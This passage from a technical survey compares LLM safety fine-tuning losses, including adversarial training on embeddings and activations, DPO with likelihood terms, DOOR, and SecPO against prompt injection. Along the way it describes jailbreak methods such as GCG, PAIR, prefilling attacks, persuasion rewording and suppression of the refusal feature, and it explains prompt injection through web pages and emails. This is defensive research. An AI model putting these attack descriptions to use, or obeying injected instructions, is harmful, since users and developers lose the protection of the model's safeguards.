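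The objective, with an ordinary prompt $x_u$ and its answer $y_u$, is

$$L_{\text{CAT}} = -0.5\log p(r \mid x+\delta) + 0.5\log p(y^- \mid x+\delta) - 1.0\log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and the ordinary conversations again come from UltraChat. Each batch has seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt, which gives the likelihood term more varied text and a less noisy gradient. This ratio doesn't multiply the term's weight by seven, because the formula averages the two kinds of example separately.

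CAT uses the plain log-probability as its away loss. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's version but could not find a setting that made a model both robust and reasonably useful. However, in early experiments the plain version tended to dominate training. Models overtrained on it stopped answering harmless requests, despite the likelihood term meant to prevent this. The toward loss caused similar problems.

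They responded with cut-offs, at −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. For a single token, these correspond to a probability of 0.7% for the harmful token and 61% for the refusal token. Past the cut-off, a loss should have almost no further influence. The printed formula, for a loss $L'$ and a cut-off $c$, does the opposite:

$$L = \begin{cases} 0.999c + 0.001L' & \text{if } L' > c \\ L' & \text{if } L' \le c \end{cases}$$

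As printed, the loss has a thousandth of its normal strength until it reaches the cut-off, and full strength afterwards. In the appendix, Xhonneux and colleagues describe clamping values below the cut-off, as their purpose requires, so the two cases are probably swapped.

A later experiment supports that reading. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, found that the original cut-offs damaged their models, so they relaxed the cut-offs to −3 and 1. They measured quality by a length-corrected win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the answers to those of an older OpenAI model. With the relaxed cut-offs, the win rate rose in four of six models, for instance from 23.6% to 36.7% in Vicuna 7B, though it fell from 52.5% to 45.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. If the printed formula were right, relaxing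 the cut-offs would have applied the full pressure sooner, and most of the win rates should have fallen. The change did not come close to undoing the damage, since Vicuna had started at 76.9%.

### What CAT costs

The table shows each model before and after CAT. The last two columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

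| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 8.14 → 7.39 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.76 → 4.64 | 38.9 → 38.3 | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.74 → 5.81 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 7.28 → 5.51 | 60.3 → 56.7 | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.27 → 6.04 | 43.2 → 43.0 | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

(The paper's table labels the Zephyr result with the name of another method, but the text and the training settings identify it as CAT.)

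Robustness to altered embeddings carried over to GCG attacks in every model, but unevenly to PAIR attacks. MT-Bench scores also fell in every model. Gemma's fell by more than a point, while its MMLU score barely changed. Stray refusals are unlikely to explain Gemma's drop, since it still answered all 40 harmless requests in a separate test.

So the likelihood term did not preserve the quality of the models' written answers. The robustness losses may have outweighed it. The term may also have lowered quality itself, if UltraChat's answers are worse than the models' original ones. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that the utility data may shift a model's predictions on unrelated tasks. Training each model on UltraChat alone would have distinguished the two explanations, but they report no such run.

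### Training without utility data

The same paper includes a method with no ordinary conversations at all. Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) uses the same attack on the embeddings but replaces the toward and away losses with a preference loss called IPO:

$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{p(r \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x+\delta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

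The reference model reads the prompt without the attack.

CAPO did about as well as CAT on written answers. Phi-3-mini scored 7.53 on MT-Bench with CAPO and 7.39 with CAT, while Gemma scored 4.58 with CAPO and 4.64 with CAT. The GCG and PAIR attacks both failed on all 40 requests against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO. On Gemma, GCG succeeded 17.5% of the time with CAPO and 5% with CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that CAPO's loss implicitly keeps the model close to the original and so prevents it from refusing everything. However, $h$ contains only two responses to a harmful prompt and none of the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the likelihood term may still be needed.

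The target for $h$ seems a better explanation. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the loss is lowest when $h$ equals 2. If the original model finds the refusal 100 times as probable as the harmful response, the training target under attack is about 740 times, and beyond that ratio the gradient reverses. CAPO therefore has a built-in stopping point, whereas CAT needed cut-offs. Lowering $\beta$ raises the target, and the results fit this account. As $\beta$ fell from 0.5 toward zero, Gemma's MMLU accuracy dropped from about 38% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. All of these runs included the reference model, which did not prevent the collapse.

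Varying the size of the perturbation produced an even worse model, with an MMLU score of zero, but the paper is inconsistent about which sizes do the most damage. According to the main text, larger perturbations make the model more robust and less useful. In the appendix, raising the size from 0.0125 to 0.1 raises MMLU from 0 to 39% and makes the model more vulnerable to GCG. One of the two must have the direction wrong, and the main text is more plausible, since Fu and Wang found that larger perturbations quickly reduced the win rate of Vicuna trained with CAT. In both versions, the most robust settings reduce accuracy the most.

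Fine-tuning for robustness can reduce a model's general ability even without attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with the IPO loss but without perturbing the embeddings, its MMLU score fell by 4.1 points and its robustness did not improve.

Comparing CAT with CAPO also does not isolate the effect of the likelihood term, because the two differ in the form of the loss, the number of passes over the data and the perturbation size, as well as in the utility data. The comparison lacks runs of CAT without ordinary conversations and of CAPO with them.

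CAPO's success on two small models did not extend to every other model. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained CAPO and CAT from the public code and averaged the success rates of plain harmful requests and three kinds of attack. The average was 22.6% for CAPO and 7.5% for CAT on Zephyr, and 44.1% and 10.0% on Mistral. On Llama 2 the order reversed, with 0% for CAPO and 10.6% for CAT. The two methods' MMLU scores were within about two points of each other. Judging by MMLU, a loss like CAPO's, which stops at a modest target, can evidently do without utility data. This is little evidence that CAT could do the same, because its away loss has no such target.

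### Attacks on activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the model's activations at several layers while it reads a harmful prompt, then train it with toward and away losses. They found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers worked better than perturbing one. Their strongest version also attacks the embeddings.

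The experiments used UltraChat in two ways to retain ordinary behaviour. For Llama 2, they alternated adversarial training with cross-entropy fine-tuning on the conversations. For Llama 3, they penalised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's on the same conversations. Cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce UltraChat's words, whereas the KL penalty trains it to match the original model's predictions at each point in the conversations.

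Sheshadri and colleagues report that the KL penalty generally performed better, but their main results use each approach on a different model, so they can't show how much better it was. With the penalty, Llama 3 8B's score on a one-turn version of MT-Bench fell from 8.39 to 8.29, a change smaller than the standard error, while GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%.

Two other groups tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released and found more damage. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 6.54, and *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 7.33 to 6.73. The one-turn test may have missed a weakness that shows up in longer exchanges.

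Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, have no likelihood term. As Yu and colleagues describe them, they interrupt a model's internal process of gathering information about an unsafe request. The method also preserves ordinary behaviour through activations, keeping those for ordinary conversations close to the original model's. As with ACT, these fixed targets prevent total collapse but not smaller shifts that affect the output.

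### Removing the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, uses no search. They subtract a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They call the resulting direction the refusal feature, because it seems to determine whether models refuse. Successful jailbreaks moved the activations of harmful prompts against this direction, which made the prompts look harmless. ReFAT therefore removes the direction from the activations on some harmful prompts during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. The refusal feature changes as the model does, so they recompute it every four steps.

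ReFAT's objective is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on refusals and on helpful answers, with no away loss. Its training data consists of 5,000 harmful prompts, 5,000 UltraChat conversations and 150 harmless requests that sound risky.

| Model | MT-Bench before | Refusal training only | ReFAT | GCG before | GCG after ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.98 | 27.1 | 13.3 |
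| Mistral 7B | 7.02 | 6.70 | 6.94 | 63.5 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.60 | 6.46 | 6.53 | 61.4 | 11.6 |

Yu and colleagues credit the utility data for keeping these losses small, but they didn't train a model without those data. The absence of an away loss is at least as plausible an explanation. But CAT, which has an away loss, also lowered MT-Bench scores only slightly in their experiments, by 0.30 points for Llama 3, 0.17 for Mistral and 0.10 for Gemma. In the original CAT experiments, an earlier version of Mistral lost 0.93 points. Differences of that size between two papers suggest that the tuning and the starting model matter about as much as the choice of method.

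### MixAT and a comparison of retention terms

Training only on perturbed embeddings leaves a model open to attacks that rewrite the whole request, so Dékány and colleagues combine embedding perturbations with rewording in a method called MixAT. In half of the batches, MixAT takes harmful requests that a language model has reworded with one of 40 persuasion strategies and perturbs their embeddings. In the other half, it perturbs the embeddings of the original requests. MixAT uses the same losses as CAT, including cross-entropy on utility data. Changing the share of reworded requests had no clear effect on usefulness.

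For comparison, they retrained several earlier methods, including latent adversarial training (LAT) with each of its two retention terms. The last column of the table shows the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of their attacks succeeded, which is a much harder test than any single attack. MT-Bench is scored on a ten-point scale, and ARC-Easy consists of multiple-choice science questions.

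| Model | Training | Retention term | MT-Bench | MMLU | ARC-Easy | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | – | 6.14 | 56.2 | 81.0 | 100 |
| | CAT | Cross-entropy | 5.37 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 67.5 |
| | LAT | Cross-entropy | 5.44 | 22.9 | 31.7 | 52.5 |
| | LAT | KL | 6.21 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 97.5 |
| | MixAT | Cross-entropy | 5.43 | 55.8 | 81.4 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | – | 7.33 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 90 |
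| | CAT | Cross-entropy | 6.57 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| | LAT | KL | 7.22 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| | MixAT | Cross-entropy | 5.56 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | – | 8.53 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 100 |
| | CAT | Cross-entropy | 7.18 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 |
| | LAT | KL | 8.26 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 75 |
| | MixAT | Cross-entropy | 6.23 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 15 |

MixAT is by far the most robust. Dékány and colleagues also say it has the best trade-off between robustness and utility, which is true of the multiple-choice tests. But on MT-Bench it lowered Llama 3's score by 1.8 points and Qwen2.5 14B's by 2.3 points, considerably more than CAT did. Qwen2.5 32B, which is not in the table, fell from 8.54 to 7.03 on MT-Bench but lost only 0.4 points on MMLU.

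Every cross-entropy run in the table lost at least 0.7 points on MT-Bench, while the runs with a KL penalty lost at most 0.27. The closest comparison is between the two versions of LAT on Zephyr. The KL version kept its MT-Bench score and most of its MMLU score, while the cross-entropy version fell to guessing level on MMLU. The cross-entropy version still scored 5.44 on MT-Bench, about the same as CAT, so the cross-entropy term, which was computed on conversations, seems to have preserved the model's ability to hold a conversation even though the model lost much of its measured knowledge.

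The KL version on Zephyr was also hardly robust, and a penalty that stops a model from changing will naturally preserve its scores. That objection is weaker for the other two models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B, where LAT with a KL penalty was harder to break than CAT and wrote better answers. It did worse on ARC-Easy, especially with Llama 3. The attacks on activations are a likelier cause than the KL penalty, because on Zephyr the cross-entropy version of LAT lost even more on ARC-Easy.

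These results suggest that part of the drop in MT-Bench score comes from the likelihood term's targets, though they aren't a controlled test of cross-entropy against KL, since CAT and LAT differ in many other ways. Another method in the same paper supports this interpretation. It trains on the reworded requests without perturbing any embeddings, yet it lowered Zephyr's score by 0.73 points and Qwen2.5 14B's by 1.35, almost exactly as much as CAT did. Embedding attacks can't explain that drop. The two methods share the refusal losses and the cross-entropy on ordinary conversations.

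Dékány and colleagues also found a way to adjust the trade-off after training. They train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. Multiplying the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model part of the way between the original and the trained one. For MixAT on Zephyr, values from 0.5 to 1 kept much of the robustness and reduced usefulness only slightly, while values above 1 made the model refuse too much. This scales the effects of all three losses together, so the results don't isolate the likelihood term's contribution.

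### Reweighting the adversarial losses

Two papers from 2026 keep CAT's cross-entropy term on ordinary conversations and change other parts of the method. Fu and Wang's version, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the variance of the singular values of the embedding matrix, the table that holds one vector for each token. The singular values measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. Fu and Wang based the penalty on an upper limit they proved for the error of a simplified, linear transformer under attack. The limit falls as the perturbations in training grow, and it is lower when no singular value is very large or very small. The theorem covers regression problems and does not guarantee text quality.

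The table gives win rates and GCG success rates, both in per cent.

| Model | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT | GCG: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
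| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

The CAT column is the most striking result for the likelihood term. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, even though training lasted only 60 steps and seven-eighths of every batch was ordinary conversations. Refusals of harmless requests may account for part of the drop, but the term did not come close to preserving the original quality in any of the six models.

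ER-CAT led to much better answers than CAT in two of the models, much worse ones in Llama 3.1, and slightly worse ones in the other three. The gains may not come from the new embedding penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial losses a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, so the cross-entropy term counted for five times as much relative to them. When they varied the weight of the embedding penalty between 0.2 and 1, Vicuna's win rate stayed between 57% and 70%, with no steady trend. A run with the lower adversarial weight and no embedding penalty would have shown which change mattered. The experiment is still the closest this line of work has come to testing a heavier cross-entropy term, and the Llama 3.1 result suggests that more relative weight doesn't reliably help.

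The method of Zhang and colleagues, WARDEN, changes how training averages the adversarial losses over harmful prompts. An ordinary average lets many easy prompts hide a few on which attacks still succeed. WARDEN replaces it with

$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right)$$

which gives each prompt an influence proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. If three prompts have losses of 1, 2 and 4, a $\tau$ of 10 gives them 29%, 32% and 39% of the influence. A $\tau$ of 1 gives them 4%, 11% and 84%. The program adjusts $\tau$ during training, either by gradient descent or by solving for the best value at each step. The cross-entropy on ordinary conversations stays outside this formula, as a plain average with its usual weight.

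On Mistral, WARDEN lowered CAT's average attack success from 10.0% to between 5.6% and 5.8%, and CAPO's from 44.1% to 20.6% in the better of its two variants. MMLU scores hardly changed, but Zhang and colleagues didn't rate any written answers. In the experiments that rated them, MMLU scores often held steady while the answers got worse.

CAPO's lack of utility data can also matter more when WARDEN is added. On Zephyr, plain CAPO answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests, but CAPO with the better variant of WARDEN answered 47.5%. CAT, which does use utility data, still answered 97.5% with the same variant. CAPO with WARDEN answered at least 95% on Mistral and Llama 2, and one version of CAT with WARDEN fell to 65% on Llama 3 despite its utility data. Still, the Zephyr result suggests that CAPO's stopping point doesn't fully replace training on ordinary conversations.

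## Experiments with preference losses

Most experiments that combine a preference loss with a likelihood term start from DPO. The usual objective is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) - w\,\frac{\log p(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response. The first part is ordinary DPO, which can improve while both responses become less probable. The second part, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, keeps the preferred text probable in absolute terms and not just relative to the rejected one.

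The likelihood term averages over tokens, so a weight of 1 has less effect than it might seem. For a preferred response of 200 tokens and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the term's gradient with respect to the response's log-probability is at first only a tenth of DPO's. DPO's gradient shrinks as training proceeds, so the likelihood term should matter most late in training.

### Reasoning problems

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and trained on these with $w$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1. They did the same with science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows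 the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Cross-entropy on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Cross-entropy, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Adding the cross-entropy term to DPO raised accuracy on all three tests, by 11.3 points on GSM8K, but it is less clear that the term helped by preventing damage. The gain from the combined loss is close to the sum of the gains from its two parts. On ARC-Challenge, cross-entropy alone added 2.0 points, DPO alone added 5.0 and the combination added 7.0. Much of the benefit may therefore be what the model would have learned from correct solutions without DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point,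 that DPO teaches a model to tell good reasoning from bad but not necessarily to produce it.

The runs that applied cross-entropy and DPO one after the other are better evidence that the cross-entropy term protects generation quality. Cross-entropy training raised accuracy on MATH to 16.8%, and DPO then lowered it to 10.5%, below that of the original model. On GSM8K, training in the same order also gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy alone. A model can evidently lose during DPO what it has just learned, and keeping the cross-entropy term in the loss prevented this.

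Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of the preferred solutions. On GSM8K it fell under DPO, especially when DPO followed cross-entropy training, and rose when the loss included the likelihood term. On ARC-Challenge and MATH it rose slightly under DPO alone. Displacement therefore cannot fully explain DPO's failures, because DPO did not improve MATH accuracy even though it made the preferred solutions slightly more probable. Cross-entropy alone made the incorrect solutions more probable too, almost as probable as the correct ones, presumably because the two share most of their wording.

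Three more rounds, each on fresh solutions from the latest model, brought GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%. These later gains are weak evidence of the likelihood term's effect, since plain DPO had only one round. The scores also depend only on the final answer, so a garbled solution that ends in the right number counts as a success. Pang and colleagues caution that their preferred and rejected solutions came mostly from the model itself and were already fairly probable. They do not know whether the term is needed when the responses come from elsewhere.

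*AIPO* (2024) trained chat models over several rounds with a variant of DPO. Performance improved even as the preferred and rejected responses both became less probable. The final method still included a likelihood term as a precaution against rapid changes in the model's output.

### Chat models

Liu and colleagues, who use a theorem to interpret the likelihood term as a guard against unreliable rewards, also tested the term on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. They trained a Mistral-based model on about 60,000 prompts and a Gemma-based model on a mixture of about 7,000 examples. They gave the summed log-probability a coefficient of 0.005. This is substantial in the Mistral run, where $\beta$ was only 0.01, because the weight DPO itself gives to raising the preferred response's log-probability also started at 0.005.

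The preferred responses became steadily less probable under DPO, and the likelihood term greatly reduced this decline. The effect on quality was smaller. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score is the length-corrected percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's own, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

| Model | Test | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
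|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 7B | MT-Bench | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| | GSM8K | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| | ARC-Easy | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| | MBPP | 54.2 | 54.2 |

In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred the models with the likelihood term 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With so few prompts, two equally good models could easily differ by that much. The gains on GSM8K and ARC-Easy are more convincing, though they come from a separate pair of training runs that used the averaged version of the term. DPO had barely changed the GSM8K score, from 45.4 to 45.3, so the term was not repairing damage to mathematics. It seems to have taught the model something, as in the reasoning experiments.

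*Smaug*, a 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues, introduced DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO, to counter the falling likelihood of preferred responses. Mao and colleagues group it with methods that add a likelihood term, and say that these methods prevent collapse on mathematical data but do poorly on several popular chat benchmarks. Holding the model to one wording could plausibly help when only a few solutions are correct but hurt performance when many different answers would do.

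### Use in Llama 3

Meta used the combined loss to train the Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the likelihood term on preferred responses a coefficient of 0.2. The stated purpose is to stabilise DPO by preserving the desired output format and keeping the preferred responses from becoming less probable.

Meta's team also found that DPO on short texts did not harm the model's ability to handle long ones, provided that supervised fine-tuning had already made the model good at long texts. They suspect this is because DPO took fewer training steps, so the likelihood term may have contributed little.

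The combination has since become easy to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows how to set it up in TRL, a software library for this kind of training, by listing the two losses and a weight for each. Its example sets both weights to 1, which makes the cross-entropy coefficient five times the one in Llama 3.

### Splitting DPO into refusal and unlearning

The experiments so far concern general helpfulness and reasoning. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider the case where the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. They object that DPO stops raising the refusal's probability once it has pulled somewhat ahead of the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still not very probable. Their method, DOOR, replaces DPO with two separate losses.

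One is cross-entropy on the refusal. In training, the model often sees a harmful prompt followed by the opening words of a harmful answer, and learns to refuse from that point on. This prepares it for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer and leaves the model to continue. The other loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

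This is an away loss whose gradient with respect to the log-probability of the harmful answer starts at magnitude 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in these experiments, the magnitude falls to 0.18 once the answer is a hundredth as probable as it was, whereas it would stay at 1 with a plain away loss.

To preserve ordinary abilities, Zhao and colleagues add cross-entropy on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. This term has a weight of 0.8, and the two safety losses together have a weight of 0.2. Another version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a safety-trained model with the original one. A token gets twice the normal weight if the safety-trained model assigns it 32 times the probability that the original does.

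The table gives percentages, and the three attack columns show how often each attack succeeded. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, and XSTest measures over-refusal.

| Model | Training | Prefilling | GCG | Multi-turn | HellaSwag | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
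| | Refusal loss only | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| | DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| | DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 34.6 | 19.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| | Refusal loss only | 1.0 | 15.6 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| | DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| | DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

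Nearly all of DOOR's advantage over DPO against prefilling comes from cross-entropy on refusals, which alone accounts for 13.9 of the 15.5 points on Llama 3. Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason in the models' token probabilities. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of the refusal even less probability than the original model did. This likelihood displacement directly weakens the defence. Against GCG, however, the refusal loss alone did no better than DPO, and the improvement appeared only with the unlearning loss.

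In this comparison, the cross-entropy on the preferred response helped robustness more than general ability. On Llama 3, the methods scored almost the same on HellaSwag. On Gemma, DPO lost 5.8 points and DOOR lost 3.2, but DOOR still scored slightly below the refusal loss alone. HellaSwag is also a weak measure of writing, since the model only has to choose among given endings.

Zhao and colleagues appear to have used the cross-entropy term on everyday instructions at the same weight for every method they trained, so the table does not show its separate effect. As indirect evidence, they report that general ability usually fell in the first of ten passes over the data and then recovered, which they attribute to this term. They write that general ability eventually surpassed the original model's, but none of the trained models in their main results does so on HellaSwag. When training continued,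 models trained with DPO lost more ability than those trained with methods built on cross-entropy.

### SecPO and prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads, such as web pages or emails. Training against this attack differs from training against jailbreaks because the model should ignore the planted instructions and still carry out the user's request. The preferred response is therefore an ordinary helpful answer rather than a refusal.

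Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, start from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that uses DPO. For each training example, the preferred response is the original model's answer to the user's request without the injection, and the rejected response is its answer to the injected request. Their objection is to DPO's reference model. It sees the same injected text, which it often obeys, so DPO ties the new model to insecure behaviour. SecPO instead shows the reference model the clean prompt $x$, while the model in training sees the injected version $\tilde{x}$:

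$$L_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid \tilde{x})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid \tilde{x})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

For any one pair, this changes the size of the update but not its direction. Suppose the original model's log-probability for the right answer is 40 higher than for the injected one on the clean prompt, but 10 lower with the injection. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training and SecPO gives it 0.99. By the time training has restored the gap to 40, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.007, while SecPO's is still 0.5. SecPO's weight therefore stays high longest on the examples where the injection had the most influence.

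The full method also includes adversarial training. For each example, another language model rewrites the injection up to 240 times, and training uses the version that works best against the current model. Chen and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and reused the resulting injections for Qwen3.6 27B. The table compares the losses by their average on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, including AlpacaEval 2.0, and by how often a new search-based attack succeeded within 800 attempts (last column).

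| Model | Training | Average of six tests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 46.9 | 23.7 | 100 |
| | DPO, fixed injections | 47.3 | 24.0 | 89.1 |
| | DPO, adversarial | 47.1 | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| | SecPO, adversarial | 47.5 | 23.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 88.9 | 80.6 | 100 |
| | DPO, fixed injections | 88.4 | 81.6 | 93.7 |
| | DPO, adversarial | 88.5 | 81.9 | 60.9 |
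| | SecPO, adversarial | 89.1 | 82.9 | 13.3 |

In a test where the model used tools such as email and chat, the same kind of attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO version of Qwen, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and 11.3% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The SecPO model completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks there, about as many as the original model.

These results are the clearest case of a strongly robust model keeping its quality without a likelihood term or separate utility data, since SecPO uses neither. The task helps explain this, because every preferred response is a useful answer written by the original model, so the robustness training also trains the model to answer well. Chen and colleagues also made only one pass over 19,157 pairs and updated only a small set of added weights. DPO with adversarial training had the same advantages, yet Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 24.0 to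 19.4, while the six-test average hardly changed. The drop may be partly noise, since the margins of error overlap and Qwen's score did not fall.

### Embedding attacks within DPO

Before settling on rewritten text, Chen and colleagues tried attacking embeddings, which takes less compute. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injection and tuned them for five or ten steps to make the injected answer more probable, then updated Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. The attack success column here is measured on fixed text injections, which are much weaker than the 800-attempt search.

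| Position of the vectors | Steps | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text injections only) | – | 46.7 | 84.4 | 24.0 | 1.8 |
| Scattered at random | 5 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| | 10 | 40.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Between sentences | 5 | 45.2 | 83.0 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| | 10 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| End of the injection | 5 | 46.7 | 83.5 | 19.6 | 4.4 |
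| | 10 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 17.0 | 2.2 |

With the vectors between sentences, going from five steps to ten cut MMLU-Pro from 45.2% to 25.9% and GSM8K from 83.0% to 69.7%. Robustness improved slightly but never matched that of training on plain text. At five steps, knowledge and mathematics scores were almost intact, but the AlpacaEval win rate had already fallen by 4.4 to 5.7 points.

All six runs kept DPO's reference model, which is meant to stop the trained model from drifting too far, but it did not prevent the damage. CAPO, which also combines embedding attacks with a preference loss, did less damage at moderate settings, perhaps because it limits the size of each perturbation. Chen and colleagues mention no limit other than the number and size of the steps. They did not try the attack with a likelihood term, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the damage.

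### Reshaping the loss

Instead of adding a term to counter DPO's push against the rejected response, a developer can weaken the push itself. In MaPPO, Lan and colleagues use a reward model to score both responses and multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by the difference in score, $\Delta$:

$$L_{\text{MaPPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \Delta\,\beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

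When $\Delta$ is 1, the MaPPO loss is the same as DPO's. When $\Delta$ is 0, the rejected response drops out and the loss only raises the probability of the preferred one, much as a likelihood term does. For the two correct answers to the printer question, $\Delta$ is only 0.04. DPO had made the preferred answer far less probable, whereas MaPPO raised its log-probability from −14.3 to −10.4. The rejected answer's log-probability still fell to −321.1. Because $\Delta$ is so small for this pair, most of that fall probably came from training on other pairs.

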